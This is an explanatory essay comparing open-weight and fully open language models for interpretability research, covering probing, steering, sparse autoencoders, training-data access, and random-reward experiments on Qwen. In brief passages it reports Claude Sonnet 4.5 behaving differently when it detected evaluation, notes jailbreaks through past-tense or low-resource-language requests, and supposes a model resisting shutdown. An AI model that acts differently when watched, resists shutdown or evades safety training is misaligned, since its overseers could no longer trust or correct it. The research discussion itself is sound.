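# Choosing models for interpretability research: widely used open-weight models or fully open research models

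## What developers release and why researchers must choose

Interpretability research tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers who want to study a language model in this way must first choose which model to use.

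Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are capable and popular open-weight models. Anyone who accepts the licence can download their weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, but the companies don't release the training data. Fully open models, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), come with weights, training data, training code and copies of the model saved partway through training, but they have usually been less capable than open-weight models. With a closed model, such as ChatGPT in a browser, outsiders can only enter text and read the model's reply.

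Usage of these terms varies. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts Pythia and OLMo as open-weight models that offer more than their weights. Meta markets Llama as "open source", but the people who run the European Open Source AI Index object because Meta opens little beyond the weights, which they call "the most inscrutable component".

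### What researchers do to a model

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers for each token and computes a new list. These numbers, called activations, exist only while the model processes a particular input, whereas the model's weights stay the same across inputs.

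The simplest thing to do with activations is to record them. A researcher might run a few thousand sentences through a model, half in the past tense and half in the present, save the activations at layer 12, and train a small classifier (a probe) to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, layer 12 contains information about tense. According to Barez and colleagues, this line of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, with studies testing whether probes could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. However, a probe can succeed even if the information it finds has no effect on what the model writes.

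To test whether part of a model affects its output, a researcher has to change that part. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher saves an activation from the Italy prompt, such as the whole list of numbers at layer 12 for the word "Italy", and writes it over the matching list in the France prompt. If the answer changes to "Rome", the overwritten numbers carried the information that decided the answer. If it stays "Paris", the researcher tries another layer or word. This is called an activation intervention. With enough of them, researchers can identify a circuit, which is the set of components that together produce a behaviour.

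Steering is an intervention meant to control the model. In one common method, the researcher averages a layer's activations over polite replies and subtracts the average over rude ones to get a direction v. On later runs, the researcher replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the replies become more polite and remain coherent. At high α, they often become incoherent.

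Individual activations tend to be hard to interpret, because the same number may be high for French text, for legal citations and for DNA sequences. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to untangle them. In the basic version, it takes an activation list h, computes a much longer list of features f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and then rebuilds the original as ĥ = Vf + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

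‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are above zero at any moment. The researcher then collects the passages on which a given feature is high and tries to name what they have in common. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters. Training an SAE requires running the model over a great deal of text, but it does not change the model's weights.

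All of these operations require access to the model's internals. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider gives access to internal states, so outsiders who want to work this way must use a model they can download or one that a third party hosts with its internals exposed.

### How training produces a model

Developers make a language model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In post-training, they adjust the weights further on a much smaller, more selective set of examples to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoner.

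Instella, a small fully open model from the chipmaker AMD, was trained in this sequence. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, pretrained it from scratch on 4.07 trillion tokens of general text, code and mathematics. In a second stage, they trained it on 58 billion tokens meant to improve reasoning, knowledge and arithmetic. Post-training began with 2.3 million pairs of instructions and good responses and ended with preference training, which pushes the model towards the answers that a dataset marks as better.

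A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. AMD gave the model a separate name at the end of each stage, but developers also save checkpoints at intervals within a stage, and these intermediate checkpoints matter most for research on how models learn. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. Liu and colleagues ran the second pretraining stage three times with different seeds and merged the three sets of weights into one.

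### The parts of a release

A developer can publish or withhold each part of this process separately, and each part opens up different experiments.

- Weights. These are the precondition for everything described above: probes, interventions, steering and SAEs.
- Architecture. This is the description of the layers, their sizes and how they connect. Without it, a researcher couldn't say which numbers in the file belong to layer 12.
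- Inference code, meaning the code that runs the model, together with the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. Weights, tokenizer, architecture and running code make up the whole of what Michaelov and colleagues require of an open-weight model.
- Pretraining data. With the text in hand, a researcher can check whether a test question was in it (contamination), search for the documents that a model's output repeats word for word, or estimate how much a given document influenced the weights. It is also the natural text on which to train an SAE. For an open-weight model, the researcher has to substitute some other large collection and hope that it is similar enough.
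- Data order. This tells a researcher what a model had and had not yet processed at any given checkpoint. EleutherAI trained all eight sizes of Pythia on about 300 billion tokens each, in exactly the same order, according to the project's documentation as reproduced by ecosyste.ms. A researcher can therefore compare a small and a large Pythia at the same step and know that the difference doesn't come from the text.
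- Intermediate checkpoints. Running the same probe or intervention on a series of them shows when a feature or circuit forms, and whether it does so gradually or all at once.
- Training code. This lets a researcher repeat the training with one thing changed, for example with some documents removed or a new seed. For small models EleutherAI has done the reseeding itself: EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection includes retrained copies of a 14-million-parameter Pythia, with information on the training data for each seed.
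- Training logs. These record how the run went, including its accidents. One size of Pythia, the one with a billion parameters, uses a different number format from its siblings because its error shot up late in training under the original format and the developers couldn't fix it. Anyone who compares Pythia sizes should know that.
- Post-training data. Alongside the base model's weights, this lets a researcher ask which examples introduced a behaviour that the assistant shows and the base model doesn't.

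The first three items are enough for a large share of published interpretability work. The others help researchers study where a model's internal structure came from. Barez and colleagues cover this question in two chapters of their survey, one on learning dynamics and one on tracing behaviour to training data.

### Where the main families stand

The European Open Source AI Index, which is supported by the Dutch Research Council, assesses models component by component. The table below follows its entries, dated between April 2025 and April 2026, on *Llama 4*, *QwQ-32B*, *Qwen-Coder*, *Gemma*, *Pythia*, *OLMo*, *SmolLM* and *Apertus*. SmolLM is a family of small models from Hugging Face, a platform company. Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort. The index has no category for intermediate checkpoints, so the information in that column for Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM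 comes from Michaelov and colleagues.

| Family (model assessed) | Weights | Training code | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Intermediate checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama (Llama 4) | Yes, after signing a licence | No, inference code only | No, a brief description | No | None listed |
| Qwen (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-Coder) | Yes, but no base model for Qwen3-Coder | Sparse, some fine-tuning examples | No | No | None listed |
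| Gemma (Gemma 3) | Yes, after accepting terms | No | No | No | None listed |
| Pythia (6.9B and a chat version) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the chat version | Yes |
| OLMo (Olmo 3.1 32B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmolLM (SmolLM3 3B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus (70B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, "many stages" |

Some of these families have newer models. Google has released Gemma 4, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, also classes as open-weight. The Swiss AI Initiative has released Apertus v1.5, with separate weights for the base model and for several post-training steps.

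The current version of the European Open Source AI Index, from 27 August 2026, shows the same pattern. Its list of about 120 entries appears to run from most to least open. Apertus, OLMo, SmolLM and Pythia are in the first eight places, Gemma and Llama 4 are in the eighties, and Qwen is sixth from the end. Alibaba documents very little about how it makes its models, which may explain why Qwen ranks below Llama 4 even though QwQ-32B has a more permissive licence. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* could not find even basic information on how the company crawls the web. For someone who wants to train probes, the difference between Qwen and Llama hardly matters, because both are released with weights but without training data.

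A second ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, gives the Olmo 3 and Apertus models 16 of 18 points, which it reports as 89 out of 100. They lose the other two points over the licence terms of their data, which matter more to a company than to a researcher. Neither index scores intermediate checkpoints or data order separately, so a high score is only a rough guide to how useful a model is for studying training. Ai2's own list is more useful here. The team promises full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs in its announcement of *Olmo 3* on Interconnects.

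Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and fully open. For Llama Nemotron, from July 2025, Nvidia post-trained a finished Llama model into a reasoning model. Nvidia published the post-training data and the code, according to the index's entry on *Llama Nemotron*, but Meta has not disclosed the data it used to pretrain Llama. A researcher can therefore study what Nvidia's post-training did to the model but can't look up what Llama had learned beforehand.

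Nvidia pretrained its later Nemotron models itself and released much more. Its page for *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* describes the family as having "open weights, training data, and recipes". The technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a collection of post-training data and new pretraining datasets, including 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub. It also lists four sets of weights, none from partway through pretraining: the base model, the post-trained model, a compressed version of the post-trained model, and a separate model that Nvidia used to grade answers during post-training.

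Artificial Analysis gives Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a newer member of the family, two points out of three for access to data because Nvidia fully described the data mixture and released a substantial part of it. Olmo 3 gets all three points. That one point accounts for the whole difference between their overall scores of 83 and 89, but the unreleased data can determine whether an experiment works. A researcher who finds a sentence in the released data knows that it was available in training. If the search finds nothing, the sentence may still be in the part Nvidia kept, so the researcher can't conclude that the model produced it without having been trained on it.

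### The dispute

Some researchers favour popular open-weight models because they are more capable and more widely used. Some behaviours, including several that worry safety researchers, may not appear at all in weaker models, and a finding about Llama or Qwen applies to models that many people run. Other researchers favour fully open models because they allow greater scientific control. Knowing what text a model was trained on and in what order, and being able to examine the model at many points during training, lets researchers rule out explanations that they couldn't rule out from the final weights alone.

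Few researchers think all work should use one kind of model. Michaelov and colleagues want researchers to pick the most completely documented model where they can, but accept that weights alone are enough for evaluating and comparing models, and sometimes for mechanistic work. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises social scientists to start with small, open models, mainly so that others can replicate their findings, but leaves room to move to a larger model when the task requires one. Researchers disagree about which kind of model should be the default and how good a reason a study needs for departing from it.

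## Which conclusions weights alone can support

Whether researchers need a model's training data depends on what they want to conclude. Michaelov and colleagues sort language model research by goal and consider whether a closed model or an open-weight model would be enough for each.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence proof: some model did this at least once | Yes | Yes |
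| Producing solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation: what a model does | Only in principle | Yes |
| Comparison: how models differ | Only in principle | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability: explaining a model from its outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model from its internals | No | Sometimes |

One occurrence is enough to prove that a behavior exists. If a chatbot once told a user how to pick a lock, later updates don't change that fact. Similarly, a conclusion can rest on a mathematical proof written by a closed model, because mathematicians can check the proof without knowing anything about the model.

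The other goals involve claims that should remain true over time, which are hard to defend when they rest on closed models. Michaelov and colleagues first point out that a provider can change a closed model without changing its name. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison, because neither version is still available. Downloaded weights don't change, but researchers should keep their own copy and record their hardware and software, which can also affect the output.

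The credit assignment problem arises because a chatbot may contain hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator as well as a language model. If the chatbot is good at arithmetic, the calculator may be the reason. Someone who has the weights can run the language model by itself.

The remaining problem, information restriction, is that a chat window returns only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, a researcher would want to know whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The reply alone can't show this, because the model's top guess may be some other word. Asking the model which of the two makes more sense is a different test, which favours larger and more heavily post-trained models.

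Open weights remove all three obstacles, which is why the last column has a run of "yes" entries. But the "yes" for behavioural interpretability seems too generous. In a checklist at the end of their own paper, Michaelov and colleagues ask anyone who explains a model's behaviour to know enough about its design, including its training data, to rule out confounds. Suppose a Qwen model solves 90% of a set of mathematics problems. The score is a fact about the model, but it is doubtful whether the model has learned this kind of mathematics as long as the problems might have been in its training data.

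Weights alone are only sometimes enough for mechanistic work, because some questions about a model's internals are really about its training. Answering those questions may require the data, the checkpoints or the training code. Writing down the causal relationships makes it clearer which questions need more than the weights.

### The activation effect and the data effect

Training takes several ingredients and produces weights, θ:

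θ = Train(D, o, A, L, s)

Here D is the training text, o the order in which the model processes it, A the architecture, L the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and s the seed. Post-training is another step of the same kind that starts from the existing weights. When someone uses the model, the weights and an input x produce the output:

y = f(x; θ)

D does not appear in the second equation. Training data affects behaviour only through the weights, so a researcher who has θ can compute everything the model does without seeing the data. This is why open weights are enough for many purposes. But nobody can invert the first equation to recover how the model was trained. Different combinations of data, order and seed could have produced a model that behaves in much the same way, and a researcher can't tell from the finished weights which combination was used.

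An intervention on activations stays within the second equation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which do(h := h′) stands for the activation intervention that replaces h with h′. If m measures something about the output, such as the probability of the word "Paris", then

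activation effect = average over prompts x of [ m(f(x; θ) with do(h := h′)) − m(f(x; θ)) ]

Both terms contain the same θ. The researcher runs each prompt with and without the change and subtracts one result from the other. This takes the weights, some prompts and a modest amount of computing. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) explicitly restricts its causal claims to "interventions within a fixed trained model". Other interpretability papers could usefully state the same limit.

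Now let D′ be the training data with some documents taken out. With the architecture and the objective unchanged,

data effect = average over seeds s of [ m(f(x; Train(D′, s))) − m(f(x; Train(D, s))) ]

To compute this, a researcher needs D to make D′, the training code to train on D′, and enough runs to take an average. One run on each dataset can't separate the effect of the missing documents from that of the seed. Even the average can mislead. In a toy prediction task in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025), removing one training example moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between retrained models.

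The data effect also depends on exactly what the researcher imagines changing. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this using a close variant of the formula above, in which the second term is the one model that actually exists. On an image classifier small enough for exact calculations, removing a training example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most. For language models, the order of the text matters too, because documents that come late in training tend to have more influence. Shuffling the data and retraining therefore measures something different from a document's effect on this particular run.

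Compute is the bigger obstacle. One 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo was pretrained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, and every term in the average would require another run like that. Researchers mostly use approximations instead. Influence functions estimate how the finished weights would shift if one training example counted for slightly more or less. TracIn, another method that Barez and colleagues describe, adds up across saved checkpoints how much a training step on a given document would also have improved the answer in question. These methods avoid retraining, but they still need the candidate documents, which a researcher can't even list for Llama, and TracIn needs the checkpoints as well. They can also be unreliable. According to *f-INE* (2025), three popular estimators, including influence functions and TracIn, give inconsistent results when the training data comes in a different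 order. So a full release makes the data effect measurable in principle, but for a large model the measurement is usually either very compute-intensive or rough.

Researchers who have only the weights can partly study how a model learns by continuing to train it on new text. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) uses this continued pretraining to track how the circuits for recalling knowledge form in models such as GPT-2 Small. The method measures the effect of adding text to a finished model. A model that has already processed trillions of tokens may learn a fact quite differently from one that starts with random weights, so such experiments are weak evidence about how Llama learned what it knew when Meta released it.

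### A worked example: recalling a fact

A language model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and some component inside the model must supply the city. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) looks for such components in 17 models, including a Llama with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. Each layer of these models has an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which transforms the activations of each word separately.

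They took 100 factual statements that the model completed correctly, ran each one normally, and saved the activations. They then ran each statement again with random noise added to the subject (such as "The Eiffel Tower"), which made the right answer ("Paris") less likely. On a third run they kept the noise but restored the saved activation of one component at the subject's last token. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that component carries information about the answer, and the size of the recovery is its indirect effect.

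Finally, they repeated the repair in the layers where the effect was most concentrated, this time holding some modules at their noisy values to find out which ones the recovery depended on. In the small Llama, holding the MLPs at their noisy values removed 89.40% of the recovery, while holding the attention modules removed 10.82%. In a separate test, they set the output of modules in five neighbouring layers to zero. Zeroing the early MLPs greatly reduced the share of the model's 50 most likely next tokens that related to the subject.

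A researcher can conclude from this that, in this Llama and for statements like these, early MLPs at the end of the subject play a large causal role in recalling the fact. Reaching this conclusion required no training data.

Ablation experiments, which remove or disable a component, have limits that access to training data wouldn't lift. Joshi and colleagues point out that an ablation establishes the effect of that particular ablation and doesn't prove that the behaviour has a unique location. The measured effect also depends on the method of removal. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares two ways of removing the subject from a factual prompt. The largest effect for any five neighbouring attention layers at the last token was 20.2% when the subject was obscured with random noise and 42.6% when it was replaced with a value chosen by optimisation. Researchers concerned about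 these limits can run more ablations on the same weights.

The questions about the component's history are another matter. After all these experiments on Llama, a researcher still wouldn't know:

- which documents taught the model where the Eiffel Tower is, and how many of them there were;
- whether it would still answer "Paris" if Meta had left those documents out;
- at what point in training the early MLPs took on this job, and what the model relied on before then;
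- whether a run with another seed would have put the job somewhere else;
- why the job ended up in the MLPs at all.

Choe and colleagues faced the last of these questions. In Qwen models, restoring early attention modules had a large effect, and blocking those modules hurt recall badly. They checked subject length, MLP width, the number and type of attention components, the tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern across models. They suspect that design choices interacted with how training went. Training data is another obvious candidate, but outsiders can't compare it. Model family doesn't fully predict the pattern either, because a Llama with 3 billion parameters also lost the most recall when they blocked its early attention modules.

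The researchers did learn one thing about the models' history from weights alone. DeepSeek had further trained finished Qwen and Llama models to imitate its reasoning model, R1. The resulting models mostly kept the recall pattern of the model they started from, so the cause of the difference was probably in place before DeepSeek's training began. Comparing related models can narrow down when a property arose, but only to the interval between two releases.

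The gaps are much smaller with a fully open model. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed factual recall through 40 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and the final model. They traced which components contributed to each answer, without ablating them. The model first got 80% of facts about locations right at around step 25,000, but didn't reach 80% on facts whose answer is a person's name until about step 70,000. The number of attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module) taking part rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The MLPs were more stable than the heads that served only particular answers, which kept changing so much that even the last checkpoint before the final model shared few of them with it.

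This shows when the machinery for recall formed in one run of OLMo, but not why, and more checkpoints from the same run wouldn't show why either. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gets closer by intervening on training. The model's recall of facts about individuals plateaus for part of training. To study this plateau, the researchers trained a new model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns with those from a saved checkpoint of the earlier run. Together with the observed changes in attention patterns, the results suggest that the circuit for recall forms during the plateau, before performance improves. An experiment like this needs a training run that the researchers control.

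### The case for asking why a behaviour developed

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI should focus on questions of this second sort. Most interpretability research is about why a model did X on input Y. They accept that this is useful, for instance to a company that has to vouch for its product, but regard it as fundamentally limited. They consider "why did the model develop this behavior?" the more scientific question.

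They argue partly that an explanation of one set of weights applies only to those weights, while an account of the training process should apply to any model the process produces. They also think that knowing the training history helps researchers avoid misreading what they find. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of picture, and for a time they seemed a promising way to understand the network. Later work found that such neurons can harm performance, and then that they are left over from early training. A researcher who studied only the finished network could easily have mistaken these by-products for part of how it classifies images.

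The rest of the case is about control. Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, intervening when training is heading towards a bad result, and designing a training procedure that reliably gives the desired result. Developers can already predict a model's overall error from its size and planned computing power, but they have no comparable way to predict biases and dangerous behaviours.

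Two of the paper's six authors, Stella Biderman and Catherine Arnett, work at EleutherAI, which makes Pythia, and Arnett is also an author of Michaelov and colleagues' framework. So some of the people arguing for studying training also build models for that purpose. The two papers are not independent of each other, though this doesn't count against the argument.

Studying a single model limits how far a conclusion generalizes, but that limit doesn't seem specific to open-weight models. Choe and colleagues had no training data, but by testing 17 models they found that an account of factual recall based on the GPT family doesn't fit Qwen. Hakimi and colleagues had an unusually complete training history, but for only one run. General claims need evidence from varied models, and a fully open release helps provide it mainly when somebody can afford to train more models.

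"More scientific" is also too strong. A physiologist who explains how the heart pumps blood hasn't done inferior science by leaving out how hearts evolved. Biderman and colleagues ask that an interpretation predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour, and a claim about a fixed Llama can meet that standard. Their point about misreading is harder to answer. They note that sparse autoencoders yield plausible-looking features even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. But comparing a model against such a network requires only the architecture, so users of Llama can do it too.

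One objection that Biderman and colleagues answer, which they call engineering sufficiency, is that AI doesn't need deeper theory because experiments, benchmarks and repairs keep making systems better. They don't dispute these improvements, but they argue that such progress is local and opaque. Without a predictive theory, developers can't foresee failures, a repair that works in one place may not work in another, and what worked at one scale offers little guidance at the next.

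The other objection, safety pragmatism, is that companies are releasing models now, so safety researchers should reduce harm with the tools they have and not wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues call this concern legitimate and agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they blame fixing problems afterwards for many recurring failures. Users have got around safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further training on harmless examples can undo it. They want research on training to add to the existing safeguards, not replace them. Their criticism is of suppressing a behaviour without finding out where it came from, not of post-training in general. Barez and colleagues, whose survey lists Biderman among its senior advisers, point out that post-training is training too, and that some unwanted behaviours,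 such as flattering the user, arise mainly at that stage.

The evidence supports only part of this reply. The examples show well enough that patches are brittle, but not that a better understanding of training would have prevented the failures, because nobody has yet used such an understanding to build a comparable model. There are early attempts, such as filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, but the general claim remains unproven.

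### Safety uses that need no account of origin

Much practical safety work needs only the model's weights. For example, a probe that detects a behaviour in new cases works whether the behaviour came from pretraining, from post-training or from someone who planted it on purpose.

Researchers can also suppress a behaviour without knowing how training produced it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's behaviour depended on signs that it was being evaluated, which made the safety results hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found a steering vector that reduced the model's awareness of being evaluated, and used it to see how the model behaved when it was less aware. The researchers didn't have a full explanation of the mechanism or its origin. Researchers have similarly used steering to control models' refusals, and those in one Google DeepMind research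 programme deliberately favour useful results like these over complete explanations.

The MLPs from the worked example also have a practical use. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a method that removes spans of MLP layers to find the span that contributes most to factual answers. A small probe then learns to estimate that span's contribution for each candidate word, and the estimate guides the model's choice of the next word. Researchers can do this without knowing which web page the facts came from.

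These conclusions hold only under the conditions tested, as Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusal. Showing that a change to an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests in one set of tests doesn't guarantee that the change will hold up against an untested jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training). Knowing how the behaviour arose might suggest where else to look for it, but the direct remedy is to test on more varied prompts, which requires only the weights.

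Weights alone are not enough to work out how to prevent a behaviour in the next model. The developer must know what to change in training, and a steering vector for the current model doesn't reveal that. Forecasting whether the behaviour will appear in a larger model also requires knowing how training affects what a model does. Sometimes diagnosis depends on the training data too. If a model writes that it would resist being shut down, it may be repeating one of the many stories about machines that do, or it may have picked up a tendency that will affect what it does as an agent. Interventions can show which activations cause the model to write the sentence and whether the same ones influence its actions. To find out whether the model developed those activations because of the stories, someone would have to train it again without them.

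## Experiments that depended on knowing the training data

Many researchers who study reasoning start from Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics and improve quickly with further training. In 2025 a group found that one of these models improved even when trained without any information about which answers were right. Qwen's training data is undisclosed, and researchers still disagree about why the model improved.

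### Random rewards that improved Qwen

The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each with the known solution and gives it a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how good the reward has to be. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra training in mathematics, and changed only the rule for assigning rewards. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them at the start.

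| Reward | Which answers receive a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer that puts something in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

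The ground-truth condition is ordinary RLVR. Random rewards, assigned by the equivalent of a coin toss, produced almost three quarters of the ordinary gain. Other reward probabilities between 0.001 and 0.7 also worked, at different speeds. With a probability of zero, the model didn't change, as expected from the mathematics.

The effect shrank on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and ground-truth rewards added 15.3. The 2025 questions are newer than anything the models could have trained on, and on those, rewards other than ground-truth rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

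Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models still improved when the reward favoured wrong answers. Two OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and made significant gains only with ground truth, and the Llama models improved little or got worse. The group also tried two recently published training methods, one that learns from a single example and one that learns from the model's own majority votes. Both worked on Qwen and, with few exceptions, failed on the other families. Anyone who had tested such a method only on Qwen could easily have credited it with gains that came from the model.

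The group's first explanation was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code before the experiment began. It did so in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code, and then predicted the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those in ordinary language. OLMo 2 7B never wrote code on these problems. Random rewards raised the share of Qwen's answers with code to 95.6%. Across the different rewards, more than half of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from language to code.

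To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also tried withholding the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then no longer helped Qwen, but the incorrect reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

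### How a coin toss can push in one direction

Random rewards ought to cancel out. The algorithm, GRPO, calculates an advantage A for each answer by comparing its reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If the rewards are random, A is zero on average for every answer, good or bad.

GRPO also limits how far a single round of training can move the model. Let r be the new probability of a token divided by its old probability. For each token the algorithm maximises

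min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds r between the two limits. Now suppose A is random. Inside the limits, positive and negative values of A push equally hard and cancel. If r has fallen below 1 − ε, the formula removes the push from negative values, and the average push is upwards. If r has risen above 1 + ε, it removes the push from positive values, and the average push is downwards.

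The two pushes don't always cancel, because a probability can't exceed 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85 and ε = 0.2. The downward push would begin at 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which the token can never reach, so only the upward push remains. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and mostly stays between them, where the pushes cancel. Over many rounds, the model assigns more probability to whatever it was already likely to write.

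When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although individual runs went up or down by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation and say it can amplify habits such as using code. In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, they also recommend running random rewards as a routine control.

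### A starting score that was too low

Part of the effect may have been a measurement error. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most understated how well the models did before training. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings or better extraction of the final answer would have raised the starting scores. In a review of the paper, Graphcore Research puts the correct starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64.3%, not 49.4%. It roughly estimates that this leaves gains of about 5 points from random rewards, 10 from incorrect ones, 15 from correct ones and none from the format reward.

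Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem. The official chat template, a fixed wrapping of text around the question, substantially lowered the base models' scores, and much of the apparent gain from training came from learning to cope with it. The corrected starting score is almost exactly what Shao and colleagues got by making the model start with Python. Both scores suggest that the model could already solve many of these problems and that almost any small intervention would reveal this, but they don't show how it gained the ability.

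### Testing Qwen for memorised questions

Contamination was an obvious possibility, because MATH-500 and its solutions had been online for years. Wu and colleagues did not have Alibaba's training data to search, so they had to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

The researchers gave the model the first 60% of each question and had it continue with the most likely token at every step. Then they measured how often it reproduced the rest of the question word for word. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only the first 40% of this question, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

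| Test (number of questions) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (272) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of questions each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

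The comparisons matter more than any single score, because some question endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and both Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of LiveMathBench. But guessing can't explain why Qwen led Llama by 54.6% to 3.8% on MATH-500 and had no lead on LiveMathBench. I consider this close to proof that Qwen had trained on the text of many MATH-500 questions.

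A low score proves much less, because a model can learn from reworded copies of a test without being able to recite the test itself. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, who works at Ai2 and co-authored *Spurious Rewards*, suspects that Qwen trained on questions with the same wording as the test but different numbers. Shao and colleagues had noticed that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, which a model that had only memorized the answers couldn't do. Lambert adds that "we can't know for sure without training data".

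According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba acknowledges possible contamination in its technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the training and validation sets of the MATH dataset are very similar.

### The same rewards on clean problems

Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, to produce problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. It combines integers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes into arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step expressions, each time using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing.

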